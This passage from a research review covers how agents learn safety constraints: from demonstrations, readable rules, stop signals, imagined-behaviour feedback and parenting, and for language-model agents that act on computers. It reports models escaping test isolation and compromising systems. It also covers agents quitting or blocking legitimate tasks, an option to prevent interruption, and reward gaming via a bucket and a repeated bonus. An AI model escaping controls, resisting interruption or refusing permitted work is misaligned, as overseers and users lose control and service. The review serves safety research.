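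In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) consider an imitator that asks the demonstrator for help when its plausible models of the demonstrator differ. They show that any event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in control throughout stays unlikely with the imitator in control. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to define which events are dangerous or to reset the environment. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues later applied the idea of asking when models differ to limits on reinforcement learning.

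The guarantee again requires the demonstrator's true policy to be among the imitator's models, and the demonstrator to be available whenever the imitator asks. It protects only against actions the demonstrator would avoid, so if a driver habitually follows too closely, the imitator may do the same without asking the driver.

Both guarantees depend on help arriving before the next action. A robot arm can usually stop and wait, but a car on a motorway keeps moving while a distracted passenger gets ready to help.

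## Safety rules that people can read

A supervisor who blocks an unsafe action can usually say why, but a neural network trained on thousands of such decisions stores what it learned only as weights. Engineers cannot list what the network forbids or look for gaps in advance, so they may discover a gap only after an agent has exploited it, as in *Road Runner*. To correct even one mistake, they have to relabel examples, retrain the network and test it again, because the new weights may change its decisions elsewhere.

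A written rule such as "never pass a cyclist at less than 1.5 metres" avoids these problems. A reader can see that it does not cover pedestrians, and an engineer can change 1.5 to 2 without affecting any other rule. Giacobbe and Kroening wrote their Atari rules by hand, but software can also learn readable rules from human behaviour.

### Learning a formula from expert behaviour

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, infer what experts avoid from recordings of what they do. The tree is "one-class" because it needs only examples of safe behaviour. The method works as follows:

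1. Describe each recorded state and action by named features, such as speed or distance to a hazard.
2. Find the ranges in which the expert's values cluster, and split the data by the feature that separates them best.
3. Repeat this within each range. The result is a set of boxes that contain the expert's behaviour.
4. Write everything outside the boxes as a formula. It consists of clauses joined by "or", and behaviour that satisfies any clause is forbidden.
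5. Train an agent by reinforcement learning, with a cost of 1 whenever it does something forbidden.
6. Delete the clauses that the agent hardly ever violated during training.

In their example, an agent has to cross a square from the bottom left to the top right, around a forbidden area. The experts' positions fit into two boxes, one along the bottom and one up the right-hand side. With *x* and *y* as the agent's coordinates, the formula forbids

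*x* < 0.1, or *x* > 0.9,
or (0.1 < *x* < 0.7 and *y* < 0.1),
or (0.1 < *x* < 0.7 and *y* > 0.3),
or (0.7 < *x* < 0.9 and *y* < 0.1),
or (0.7 < *x* < 0.9 and *y* > 0.9).

An agent that knows nothing of the forbidden area heads diagonally across the square, which violates only the clause with *y* > 0.3. After step 6, that clause is the whole formula:

0.1 < *x* < 0.7 and *y* > 0.3.

The experts took a longer route to avoid this area, which suggests that the constraint is real. However, the short formula no longer keeps the agent inside the square, and an agent with a different goal might need the deleted clauses. In the published examples, Baert and colleagues deleted any clause that the agent violated in fewer than one in 1,000 checks. This threshold could remove a rule against a rare but serious accident.

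Their theoretical argument also has a gap. It requires the safe region to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Joining boxes does not always preserve convexity, although the paper states that it does. The two boxes in the example form an L, and the line from (0.1, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.9) passes outside it. The support for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

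### Violations and reward

Baert and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, a simple "point" robot and a car. Each had to reach a goal or push a box to it while avoiding hazards. Agents trained with the learned formulas came close to the reward and cost of the expert, an agent trained with the true constraints. MCE-ICRL, an earlier method that produces no readable formula, did not find a satisfactory policy, so the comparison does not show how a formula would perform against a neural network that had learned the constraints well.

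The researchers also transferred rules between robots and tasks. The table shows how the point robot did at reaching a goal with rules learned from different experts. The cost measures violations of the true constraints:

| Source of the rules | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching a goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Car, reaching a goal | 12.2 | 41.0 |
| Point robot, pushing a box | 0.5 | 4.5 |
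| Car, pushing a box | 0.1 | 13.9 |

Rules learned from box-pushing gave the lowest costs, but they were so restrictive that the robot earned almost no reward. Even with rules learned from its own task, the robot violated the true constraints, partly because the formula adds a cost but does not block anything.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) offers one reason why rules may transfer badly. It argues that constraints learned from demonstrations describe the states from which failure is unavoidable, not only the failures themselves. A minimum distance learned from cars, for example, would partly reflect how quickly cars can brake, so it could be too short for a lorry.

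For a more realistic test, Baert and colleagues learned rules from recordings of drivers on German motorways. Their agent had fewer collisions and left the road less often than an agent trained without constraints. It also did better than an agent with hand-designed penalties for collisions and leaving the road. The researchers could not count rule violations because nobody has a full list of the rules the drivers were following.

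The motorway formula shows why readable rules are useful. It forbids speeds below 20.67 and above 47.47, apparently in metres per second (about 74 and 171 km/h). The lower limit would penalise an agent for slowing down in a traffic jam. Another clause, which the researchers call debatable, pushes the agent into the left lane in some situations. An engineer who read the formula could remove either clause before anyone used it.

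Some formulas are harder to check. One learned for the point robot has a clause that combines seven conditions on four of the robot's 16 distance readings. Deeper trees produce longer formulas and can also forbid safe behaviour just because no expert demonstrated it.

### Rules with exceptions

A car should normally stay on the road, but it may have to leave it briefly to avoid a pothole. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) learns rules that allow such exceptions. Its agent explores a simulated road network by Q-learning. The software looks for an action that the agent ranks highest but no expert took. A second program generalises from this example to a logical rule, such as "an action is invalid if it takes the car off the road". The agent then receives a penalty for breaking the rule, and the process repeats.

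Newer rules have larger penalties, so they can override older ones. Suppose an agent gains 20 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 for each step off the road, and loses 5 for hitting the pothole. If it takes two steps off the road to avoid the pothole, it scores 18 points, compared with 15 for driving straight through it.

However, rules learned later carry larger penalties, and the most recent rule is not always the most important. If the software learned to avoid pedestrians before potholes, hitting a pothole would carry the larger penalty. While the software is forming a rule, a person can reject a clause or point to a concept it should consider. Deane and Ray demonstrate the approach in a small case study and give no violation rates.

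### Rules that block actions

Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022), in *Don't do it*, use readable rules to override the agent. In *Freeway*, for example, one rule forbids moving up when a car is close and directly above. If the agent chooses a forbidden action, the software picks a permitted one at random. The researchers either applied the rules only to the agent's random exploratory moves or checked every move. The table shows the best reward each agent reached during training:

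| Game | No rules | Exploratory moves checked | All moves checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Crossroad* | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| *Freeway* | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| *Frostbite* | 358 | 490 | 470 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 2,780 | 3,558 | 3,820 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,155 | 1,470 | 1,670 |

The rules reduced deaths or collisions in all five games, by varying amounts. They cover only the next step, so in *Ms. Pac-Man* they can allow a move that leaves the player trapped between ghosts. The researchers also chose games in which staying safe helps the score, so the higher rewards may not carry over to tasks where safety and reward conflict.

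People wrote the rules in the table by hand. Nikonova and colleagues tested a learned rule only in *Crossroad*, a simple road-crossing game. They trained a classifier to separate safe from unsafe situations based on where objects were relative to the agent. An agent using this rule learned almost as well as one using the hand-written rules.

Müller, Böcking and Färber (2022), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning by Identifying Comprehensible Constraints in Expert Demonstrations*, learned all their blocking rules from recordings. A decision tree predicted the expert's action in each state. The researchers kept either all the resulting rules or only those that covered at least 0.5% of the recorded states and matched the expert at least 95% of the time. They then used the rules to correct an agent that acted at random.

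In a pole-balancing task, the random agent scored between 8 and 95. With the full set of rules, it sometimes matched the expert and still scored 167 in bad episodes. The rules did not help in a harder walking task, where even the expert performed poorly. In a moon-landing task, the expert always tried to reach the landing pad, even from far away. The rules forced the agent to attempt the same manoeuvre, and it crashed. Müller and colleagues suggest recording demonstrations specifically for dangerous situations, so that the expert's other goals do not become safety rules.

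### Learning from stop signals

A supervisor can also simply stop an agent that seems about to do harm. The stop does not show exactly where the danger is, because a careful supervisor acts before the agent reaches it. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore model how the supervisor decides:

*P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp(−α E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)])*.

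Here *c* measures how dangerous an action is in a given state. The expectation is over what happens if the agent follows policy *π* from state *s*. Larger values of *α* and *γ* describe a more cautious supervisor. Suppose *α* = 1 and the agent is heading for a single danger of size 1. With *γ* = 0.8, the supervisor has a 28% chance of stopping it when the danger is five steps away and a 10% chance at ten steps. With *γ* = 0.98, the chance at ten steps is 56%.

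The agent uses Bayesian inference to estimate *c*, giving more weight to estimates that make the observed stops likely. Runs without a stop also count as evidence. The agent can therefore attribute a stop to a hazard ahead without treating the place where it stopped as dangerous.

In a simulated navigation task, the agent had 100 interactions with the supervisor and received ten pieces of feedback in each. It then earned about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without feedback. The supervisor was a program that followed the same formula the agent assumed, which made the inference easier than it would be with a person.

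To test whether the formula matches human judgment, Poletti and colleagues asked 100 volunteers to watch nine videos of an agent and mark when they would stop it. They plotted the answers for four videos, and in three of these the formula came close to the typical human answer for at least one tested value of *γ*. The volunteers judged recordings, so the study did not measure how quickly they would react to a moving robot.

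The agent estimates danger as a weighted sum of features from a hidden layer of a neural network. People can read this formula but not the rule the agent infers with it, because nobody knows what the features mean. For example, a large weight might show that feature 37 is dangerous without showing what feature 37 represents. If the same inference used "distance to the nearest hazard" as a feature, people could interpret its weight.

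### Named features and raw images

The readable rules for robots and games all required someone to supply named features. Baert and colleagues chose speeds and distances by hand, and Nikonova and colleagues read the positions of objects from the game's memory. A decision tree could in principle use raw pixels, but a reader would learn very little from a rule about the brightness of a single pixel.

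*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) combines written rules with neural networks that estimate whether the conditions in those rules hold. For example, a rule might forbid accelerating towards an obstacle, while a network estimates from a camera image whether there is one. People can check the rule by reading it, but they can only test the network. If the network fails to recognise a pedestrian, even a well-written rule will not apply.

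*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) tests decision trees on tasks with visual input. The trees often learned rewards that people could interpret, and the resulting policies often performed about as well as those trained with neural reward models. Models can therefore be readable even when the input is images, but a safety rule needs more consistent results than these.

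### Whether readability costs accuracy

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) compares trees with neural networks more directly. In its method, a person sees pairs of recorded runs and says which run in each pair is better. The software estimates a score for each run and fits a tree that assigns a reward to each type of situation. The reward is an average of the runs' scores per step, weighted by the time each run spent in that situation.

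Suppose a bad run scores −1 per step and a good one scores 0. If a situation occurs for 30 steps in the bad run and 10 in the good one, its reward is (30 × −1 + 10 × 0) / 40 = −0.75. An engineer can trace this number back to the runs that produced it. In simulated aircraft-handling tasks, trees with about 20 final categories were broadly competitive with neural networks.

Similar average performance can hide rare failures. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) trains a decision tree to imitate a more complex controller. The tree performed as well on average as a much larger group of trees, but in one scenario it allowed a spike in grid load. The paper suggests that the tree may not distinguish well enough between similar states and recommends additional safeguards.

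### Extracting rules from trained classifiers

Engineers can also keep a neural network and try to summarise its decisions as readable rules. Researchers measure the rules' fidelity, the share of cases in which they agree with the network.

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, two language models that screen text for harmful content. The method lists reasons for and against each decision, checks them against the words that influenced the model, and merges similar reasons into general rules. Across seven datasets, the rules' fidelity to the model ranged from 71% to 98% for Granite Guardian and from 57% to 97% for LlamaGuard.

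The highest figures are less impressive than they look. HarmBench, for example, contains only harmful requests, so a rule that labeled everything harmful would match a good classifier almost every time. Fidelity was 74% and 60% on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Gajcin and colleagues then asked 18 people to predict a classifier's decisions on ten XSTest prompts. Those shown the new rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those shown rules based on individual words. The researchers acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

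In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use software to translate a classifier's internal activity into words, select up to 16 of these words as yes-or-no variables, and combine them in a simple rule. Across six tasks, the rules' average fidelity was 76.7% with one variable and 88.8% with 16. For a classifier that detects toxic comments, the 16-variable rule had a fidelity of 90.5%, compared with 57.2% for always giving the classifier's more common answer.

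The variables do not mean quite what their names suggest. On average, the word a variable is named after appeared in the text in only about 10% of the cases where that variable was active. In one comment, the words "dark" and "shameless" activated the variable "hate". Someone who read the rule as a list of banned words would misunderstand it.

The rules were also least faithful when the classifiers were wrong, which is when an inspector most needs them. They reproduced only 66.2% of the classifiers' answers in 281 such cases, so an inspector who relied on the rules would miss about a third of the classifiers' mistakes.

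*RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to make explanations more faithful by testing them. It proposes written reasons for a reward model's preferences, checks them by intervention, and trains the explainer on the results. *AutoRule* (2025) avoids having to reconstruct a hidden rule by extracting explicit rules from a language model's reasoning about which response is better, then using them as part of the reward.

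### Supervision and storage

Human supervision can produce readable rules. Bewley and colleagues stored human preferences in a tree, and engineers could train a similar tree on a supervisor's decisions to block or stop an agent if they had named features. A Blocker's rules are hard to list, check and correct mainly because they are stored in a neural network.

Other ways of storing rules can be just as hard to read. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that shields computed by formal methods are often huge tables that list permitted actions without giving reasons. Their method adds decision trees that explain the shield in stages. In one example, an operator asks why a vehicle may not keep its speed. One tree classifies the situation as critical because an obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. Another shows that only braking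 is safe because the distance is less than 5 metres. These trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield.

A block or stop shows that the supervisor objected, but not why. If someone stops a robot in front of a glass door, the reason could be the glass, the robot's speed or a person on the other side, and each reason implies a different rule. More examples can separate these explanations, but *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) notes that learning logical safety constraints from human feedback still takes considerable effort. If the software writes down its current guess at the rule, the supervisor can correct it directly, whereas a wrong guess in a network's weights may go unnoticed until the robot reaches a different door.

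## Combining all three: feedback on imagined behaviour

If a supervisor could see what a robot would do at the next door, they could correct its wrong guess about a safety rule before it does any harm. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), which produces such previews for an agent that starts without a simulator, a reward function or a list of unsafe states.

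The method combines all three sources of knowledge. Recordings of human behaviour provide the data for a world model, which replaces the missing simulator. The world model generates imagined accidents, which safe recordings lack. People then judge these imagined events, so nobody has to react in time to prevent a real one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record behaviour in the real environment and train a world model on the recordings.
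2. Use the world model to generate short videos of hypothetical behaviour.
3. Ask a person to label what happens in them.
4. Train a reward model, a neural network that predicts the person's labels. Go back to step 2 until the person is satisfied with its predictions.
5. Let the agent act in the real environment. It simulates many sequences of actions in the world model, carries out the start of the one with the highest predicted reward, and plans again.

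In the original version, the person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The reward model consists of four networks, whose average probabilities determine the reward:

*r = p*good *R*good + *p*neutral *R*neutral + *p*unsafe *R*unsafe.

In a navigation task, *R* was 1 for a good step, 0 for a neutral one and −10 for an unsafe one. A step with a 60% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe has an expected reward of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The agent usually avoids such a step but can still take it.

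### Choosing which behaviour to show

Random behaviour rarely shows a person anything useful. ReQueST therefore searches for the trajectory *τ*, a sequence of states and actions, that maximises

*J(τ) + λ log p(τ)*.

Here *J* estimates how much a label would teach the reward model, *p* is the probability of the trajectory according to the world model, and *λ* sets how much realism counts. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of *J*, each of which produces its own videos:

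- *Uncertainty* selects behaviour on which the four networks disagree.
- *High predicted reward* selects behaviour that the agent would currently choose, which exposes mistakes it would otherwise exploit.
- *Low predicted reward* selects behaviour that the reward model considers unsafe, so that the person can confirm or correct this.
- *Novelty* selects behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

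The first criterion measures disagreement as the average KL divergence between each network's prediction and the average prediction. Suppose two networks give a step a 90% probability of being unsafe and the other two give it 10%. The average is 50%, and each network's divergence from it is about 0.37. If all four networks predict 50%, the disagreement is zero, although the average prediction is still 50%.

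The navigation task shows why it is useful to check behaviour with high predicted rewards. The first demonstrations led up and to the right into a goal region, and the reward model wrongly predicted higher rewards for going even further in that direction. The high-reward queries showed the agent going further, and the user labelled these steps as neutral.

In a driving game, the low-reward queries showed the car leaving the road as quickly as possible. Omitting these queries hurt performance more than omitting any of the other three kinds, because the training environment otherwise produced few unsafe examples. The method also worked best in this game with strictly realistic trajectories. Unrealistic ones can be more informative, but they are hard for a person to judge.

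In the navigation test, the ReQueST agent started near a trap it had never encountered in training, and it always avoided the trap. Agents trained on labels of real behaviour failed 75% of the time. A graph in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) shows that the ReQueST agent reached the goal in only about 60% to 80% of tests, so it sometimes failed without crashing.

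This test was easier than it sounds because the researchers wrote the model of movement by hand, and a query could place the agent anywhere on the map, including in the trap. In all the experiments, programs that knew the right answers stood in for users. In the driving game, the world model learned from random actions instead of recordings of safe human driving, so the experiments did not show whether such recordings would be enough.

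### A 3D test with human contractors

Rahtz and colleagues replaced the programs with people and the flat maps with a 3D arena seen from the agent's first-person view. The agent had to eat three apples by walking up to them. Two lay in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a switch. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge.

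Contractors explored the arena for up to 15 seconds at a time, with instructions to cover as much of it as possible without falling. Other contractors then watched imagined clips of 50 steps and drew a curve for each. The curve rose as the agent got closer to an apple and dropped to the lowest possible value as soon as the agent got too close to the edge. These "reward sketches" give a value for every moment, so they contain more information than three labels.

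| Human contribution | Amount | People | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the arena | 15,000 recordings | 20 | 160 |
| Sketching rewards for random behaviour | 500 clips | 1 | 8 |
| Sketching rewards for high- and low-reward behaviour | 200 clips | 1 | 2 |

The sketching may have taken longer, because the paper also gives an average of 90 seconds per sketch, which adds up to 17.5 hours. Either way, most of the human time went into the world model.

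In the version with the cliff edge, a standard reinforcement learner fell more than 900 times during training, even in the best case. ReQueST led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena. The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three and an agent that moved at random ate one. Repeated planning also made ReQueST slow. An episode of about 15 seconds took about 15 minutes to compute on 50 machines.

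All the falls counted during ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors, who must have fallen at least about 45 times (a twentieth of 900). Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent this and expected that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. Such mistakes would matter at a real cliff, where the method would transfer the risk from the agent to the people who make the recordings.

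The count also leaves out some trial runs. The researchers chose the reward model's settings by testing how well the resulting agents performed in the "real" arena, and they acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real application.

A second version of the arena contained two red blocks, and the distance between them determined the standard agent's reward. Touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The standard agent pushed them apart, collected the maximum reward and barely performed the task. Only ReQueST produced a competent agent here. Its agent gained nothing by moving the blocks because its rewards came from the reward model, but it still touched them fairly often in the smaller arenas.

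### Imagining accidents that never happened

A person can label an imagined action as dangerous only if the world model depicts the danger. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes how driving world models can fail to do this. Most of the dangerous situations in real recordings ended well, so a world model learns to predict safe endings. It may show a reckless manoeuvre ending safely, and a person watching the video would have no reason to object.

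Rahtz and colleagues tested this by removing every recording that contained an unsafe state. They trained a new world model on the rest and had contractors sketch rewards for its videos. The agent's safety did not change significantly.

This probably worked because the contractors gave the lowest rating before the agent fell. The world model therefore only had to depict the edge of the arena, which careful explorers had seen up close, and did not have to predict a fall. The contractors were told to explore as well as collect apples so that the recordings would include places near the edge.

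Some dangers have no visible warning stage. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, and by then it is too late to save it. They suggest training the world model on plastic cups and hoping that it generalises. An agent might also avoid the danger by staying close to behaviour with high ratings, but this does not work if the danger lies on the way to the goal, as the blocks did.

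Other papers add examples of danger to the training data. *ReSim* (2025) combines recordings of real driving with recordings from the CARLA driving simulator, where a program chooses the steering and speed at random. Simulated images alone would not be enough because they look too different from real ones. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* adds videos of real accidents. Neither approach requires new accidents on the road, but both rely on examples of danger instead of learning about it from safe behaviour alone.

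### Failures in the 3D arena

The world model's images were often poor. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. If the red blocks were not visible in the first image, the model placed them in arbitrary positions. These errors affected planning directly and made the contractors' ratings less consistent.

A hand-written part of the reward caused another failure. Because the sketches rewarded closeness to an apple, the best policy would have been to stand next to one without eating it. The researchers therefore added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes triggered the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away, which it could do repeatedly.

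Simpler labels did not solve the problem. When contractors labelled moments only as good, neutral or unsafe, the agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few examples of success.

The agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches, and the world model still had the same faults when the researchers trained it on 100,000 recordings. They concluded that the world model's design was probably the main limitation, so the much better video models of recent years are an obvious thing to try.

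### What newer work has tried

Later work changed how people give feedback on imagined behaviour. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023), a person sees pairs of imagined clips and chooses the one they prefer from each. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) also removes the slow search for informative clips. In its method, DROPJ, a person uses the arrow keys to drive a car inside the world model and deliberately makes mistakes. The person then compares pairs of clips from these drives and says whether each clip is safe.

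The table shows the time a user needed to train the best agent in the same driving game that Reddy and colleagues had used:

| Activity | ReQueST | DROPJ |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the computer to generate clips | 242 minutes | none |
| Driving in the world model | none | 5 minutes |
| Giving feedback | 102 minutes | 66 minutes |

Both methods also need recordings for the world model. DROPJ's recordings came from 600 games, or about five hours of play if each lasted 30 seconds, as the imagined games did.

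The safety answers affect how strongly a comparison counts. Like T-REX, DROPJ trains its reward model to predict, from the total rewards of two clips, which clip is better. If both clips are safe, the target probability for the preferred clip is 75%, which corresponds to a difference in total reward of ln 3, or about 1.1. If only one clip is safe, the target is 100%. No finite difference reaches this target, so training keeps increasing the difference between the two total rewards.

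The resulting car slowed down for bends and drove on the grass significantly less than cars trained on preferences without safety answers. It also tended to earn less reward, as expected from more cautious driving. Each result comes from ten test drives.

DROPJ's safety depends on correct answers about unsafe clips. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers for pairs in which both clips were safe, the car still rarely left the road. But its performance collapsed when more than about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

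A standard reinforcement learner spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training. Kazantzidis and colleagues count no such steps for DROPJ, because its agent trained only in the world model. However, their recordings included some deliberately unsafe driving. For real machines, they recommend using recordings of past failures or of mild, controlled accidents, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers.

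We can infer little about modern video models from these results, because DROPJ used a small world model of a 2018 design. Even when that model was trained on only 25 games and could barely depict bends, it produced a reasonably good driver, so a flat racing game evidently does not need detailed images. For comparison, Kazantzidis and colleagues mention V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on over a million hours of video.

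Researchers use newer world models for related purposes. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes two systems, World-Env and VLA-RFT, that use learned simulators to reduce risky physical practice when a robot improves an existing policy. The driving model trained on accident videos predicts what would follow each of several proposed routes, so the car can choose between them. These applications also need accurate predictions of danger, but they do not test whether people can use them to teach an agent what is unsafe.

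Sharper images might even make some errors harder to notice. The contractors in the 3D arena were told to give a neutral rating if a video was too blurry to understand, but a clear video that wrongly shows an accident ending well has no blur to alert them. *RENEW* (2026) therefore uses human preferences to repair the world model, so that an agent cannot exploit the model's errors.

### Parenting: blocking first, then longer clips

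In *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019), the agent acts in the real environment and has no world model. A human "parent" supervises it by both blocking actions and giving feedback on recorded behaviour.

In unfamiliar surroundings, the agent pauses and proposes two actions. The parent picks one, accepts either, or rejects both and asks for new proposals. The probability that the agent asks is *q^f*, where *f* is the number of times it has already asked in similar surroundings, so it always asks the first time. After three questions, the probability is 12.5% with *q* = 0.5 and about 97% with *q* = 0.99.

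In familiar surroundings, the agent records short clips of its behaviour, and the parent later compares two clips that start in the same situation. The agent learns which actions the parent prefers, without a reward model in between.

Frye and Feige tested the method in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. The table shows averages over 1,000 training runs:

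| Method | Deaths before the agent learned the best policy | Requests for guidance | Comparisons of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
| Comparisons only | 47 | none | 51 |
| Parenting, *q* = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, *q* = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The most cautious version needed about as many human answers as using comparisons alone, but it avoided almost all of the deaths because people answered before the agent acted.

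In another grid world, the agent could press a button to prevent anyone from interrupting it. After 50 questions, it did not learn to press the button in any of 100 trials, because the parent never preferred that behaviour.

Copying the parent's preferences for single actions would make the agent as short-sighted as the parent. Frye and Feige address this with "maturation", which gradually lengthens the clips. Suppose a gardener always waters plants in clockwise order, and a dry plant is two steps away in the other direction. In a one-step clip, the agent seems to be going the wrong way, but a two-step clip shows it watering the plant, so the gardener can see the benefit without having thought of the route.

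The agent first learns a policy for clips of one step. For clips of two steps, it tries out new first actions and uses the one-step policy for the second, and so on. If the parent judges each clip by the reward in it plus what the parent could earn afterwards, the process follows the rule

*V*₁*(s) = max [ r + V*parent*(s′) ]*,
*V*T*(s) = max [ r + V*T−1*(s′) ]*,

where the maximum is over the possible first actions, *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state and *T* is the length of the clip. This is value iteration, a standard method for computing the best policy. Each longer clip lets the agent plan one step further before it relies on the parent's judgement of the final position.

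In a simulated garden, the parent's policy watered about two plants in ten steps. After the agent matured to clips of four steps, it came close to the best possible result. A standard reinforcement learner watered more than five, but only after the researchers removed a bucket it could have used to make all the plants look watered.

The improvement took 1,000 questions at each of the four lengths. A person would need almost nine hours to answer all 4,000 for a tiny garden, at eight seconds each, which is roughly how long DROPJ's users took to make a comparison. The parent was a program that calculated the value of every clip exactly. A person would find longer clips harder to compare and could miss harm that happens after a clip ends.

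The agent also has to carry out an action before the parent can compare clips of it. It asks for guidance less often as its surroundings become familiar, but maturation leads it to try new combinations of actions there, and some of these could be unsafe. ReQueST avoids this danger by showing a person imagined clips, but the person can then judge only the dangers that the world model depicts. Frye and Feige suggest that a video forecast could show the parent what a proposed action would do, which would also require a world model.

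## Language-model agents that act on computers

A language-model agent acts on a computer through software tools. It reads a request, chooses an action such as opening a web page, editing a file or sending an email, reads the result and chooses again. A forecast of what its next action will do can be a sentence, such as "the payment page will open", instead of a video.

The language model behind these agents has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, so they do not start out acting at random. But they can misread a request or obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page (prompt injection). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter can stop a chatbot's harmful sentence, but nothing can take back an email once an agent has sent it.

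### Emulated tools

Building a harmless copy of every bank, mailbox and smart lock would take a great deal of work. ToolEmu, a test framework from 2023, avoids this by having a language model play the tools. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, used it to test 12 models. A test runs as follows:

1. The agent receives a request and a description of the tools it can use.
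2. When it calls a tool, a second language model makes up a plausible result. This emulator deliberately sets up situations in which a careless action would do harm.
3. When the agent has finished, another language model scores the run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

The framework's 144 cases cover 36 sets of tools and nine types of risk. The requests are harmless but leave out something important. For example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access, and the agent has to check that it has the right person.

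Li and colleagues report that 68.8% of the failures found with ToolEmu were valid real-world risks, and that even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. If the same share applied to that agent, about 16% of its runs would contain a realistic failure. This figure does not estimate how often agents fail in everyday use, because the emulator is designed to provoke mistakes. The 68.8% also covers only the dangers the emulator generated, not those it missed.

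An inaccurate emulator does more damage when developers use it for training. *EnvSimBench* (2026) notes that nobody had systematically measured how faithful emulators are, and that an agent trained on made-up results learns from wrong rewards. Errors in learned world models cause a similar problem.

Bonagiri and colleagues used ToolEmu to test a simple safeguard, telling agents to quit whenever they could not rule out harm or needed more information. On average, safety rose by 0.40 points and helpfulness fell by only 0.03 points. Just mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17 points.

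Claude 4 Sonnet improved most, from 1.01 to 2.22, and quit 72% of its tasks. Its helpfulness stayed at about 1.0, but that score was already low, and the cases were designed to be dangerous. An agent that quit this readily in ordinary work would probably be much less useful. The smallest Llama model never quit.

Quitting can also be the wrong choice. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to dispatch firefighters, where refusing could be one of the least safe responses.

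### Test environments have to be closed

An emulated bank holds no real money, so a mistake there does no harm. Tests with real software are more realistic, but they are safe for the outside world only if the agent cannot get out of the test environment.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several of its models when they got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis, published in August, focuses on how the agents worked together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked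 Hugging Face* (2026).

The models were running with reduced safeguards. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that OpenAI's production guardrails would have identified the incident as unsafe. Developers can reasonably relax safeguards in a closed environment, but an agent that escapes is then less restricted than the public version. Developers therefore have to test the isolation as thoroughly as they test the agent.

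### Predicting what a tap will do

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SeerGuard*, built a guard, a kind of shield, for agents that operate phone apps:

1. The guard reads the user's request and refuses it if it is openly harmful.
2. Before each action, a world model receives the current screenshot and the proposed action.
3. It describes in words what will happen next, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a short reason.
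4. If the label is "unsafe", the guard ends the task. Otherwise, the agent carries out the action.

The world model predicts text rather than an image because a safety decision depends on what a tap does, not on exactly how the next screen looks. Generating an image would also take much more computation.

Recordings of dangerous phone use are scarce, as are recordings of near-crashes. Yu and colleagues collected a small number by hand and had a language model write 10 safe and 10 unsafe examples for each of 100 popular apps. In one generated example, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt, and tapping the checkout button is labelled "unsafe" because it leads to an unauthorised payment. But the user asked for the purchase, so examples like this may teach the guard to block legitimate actions.

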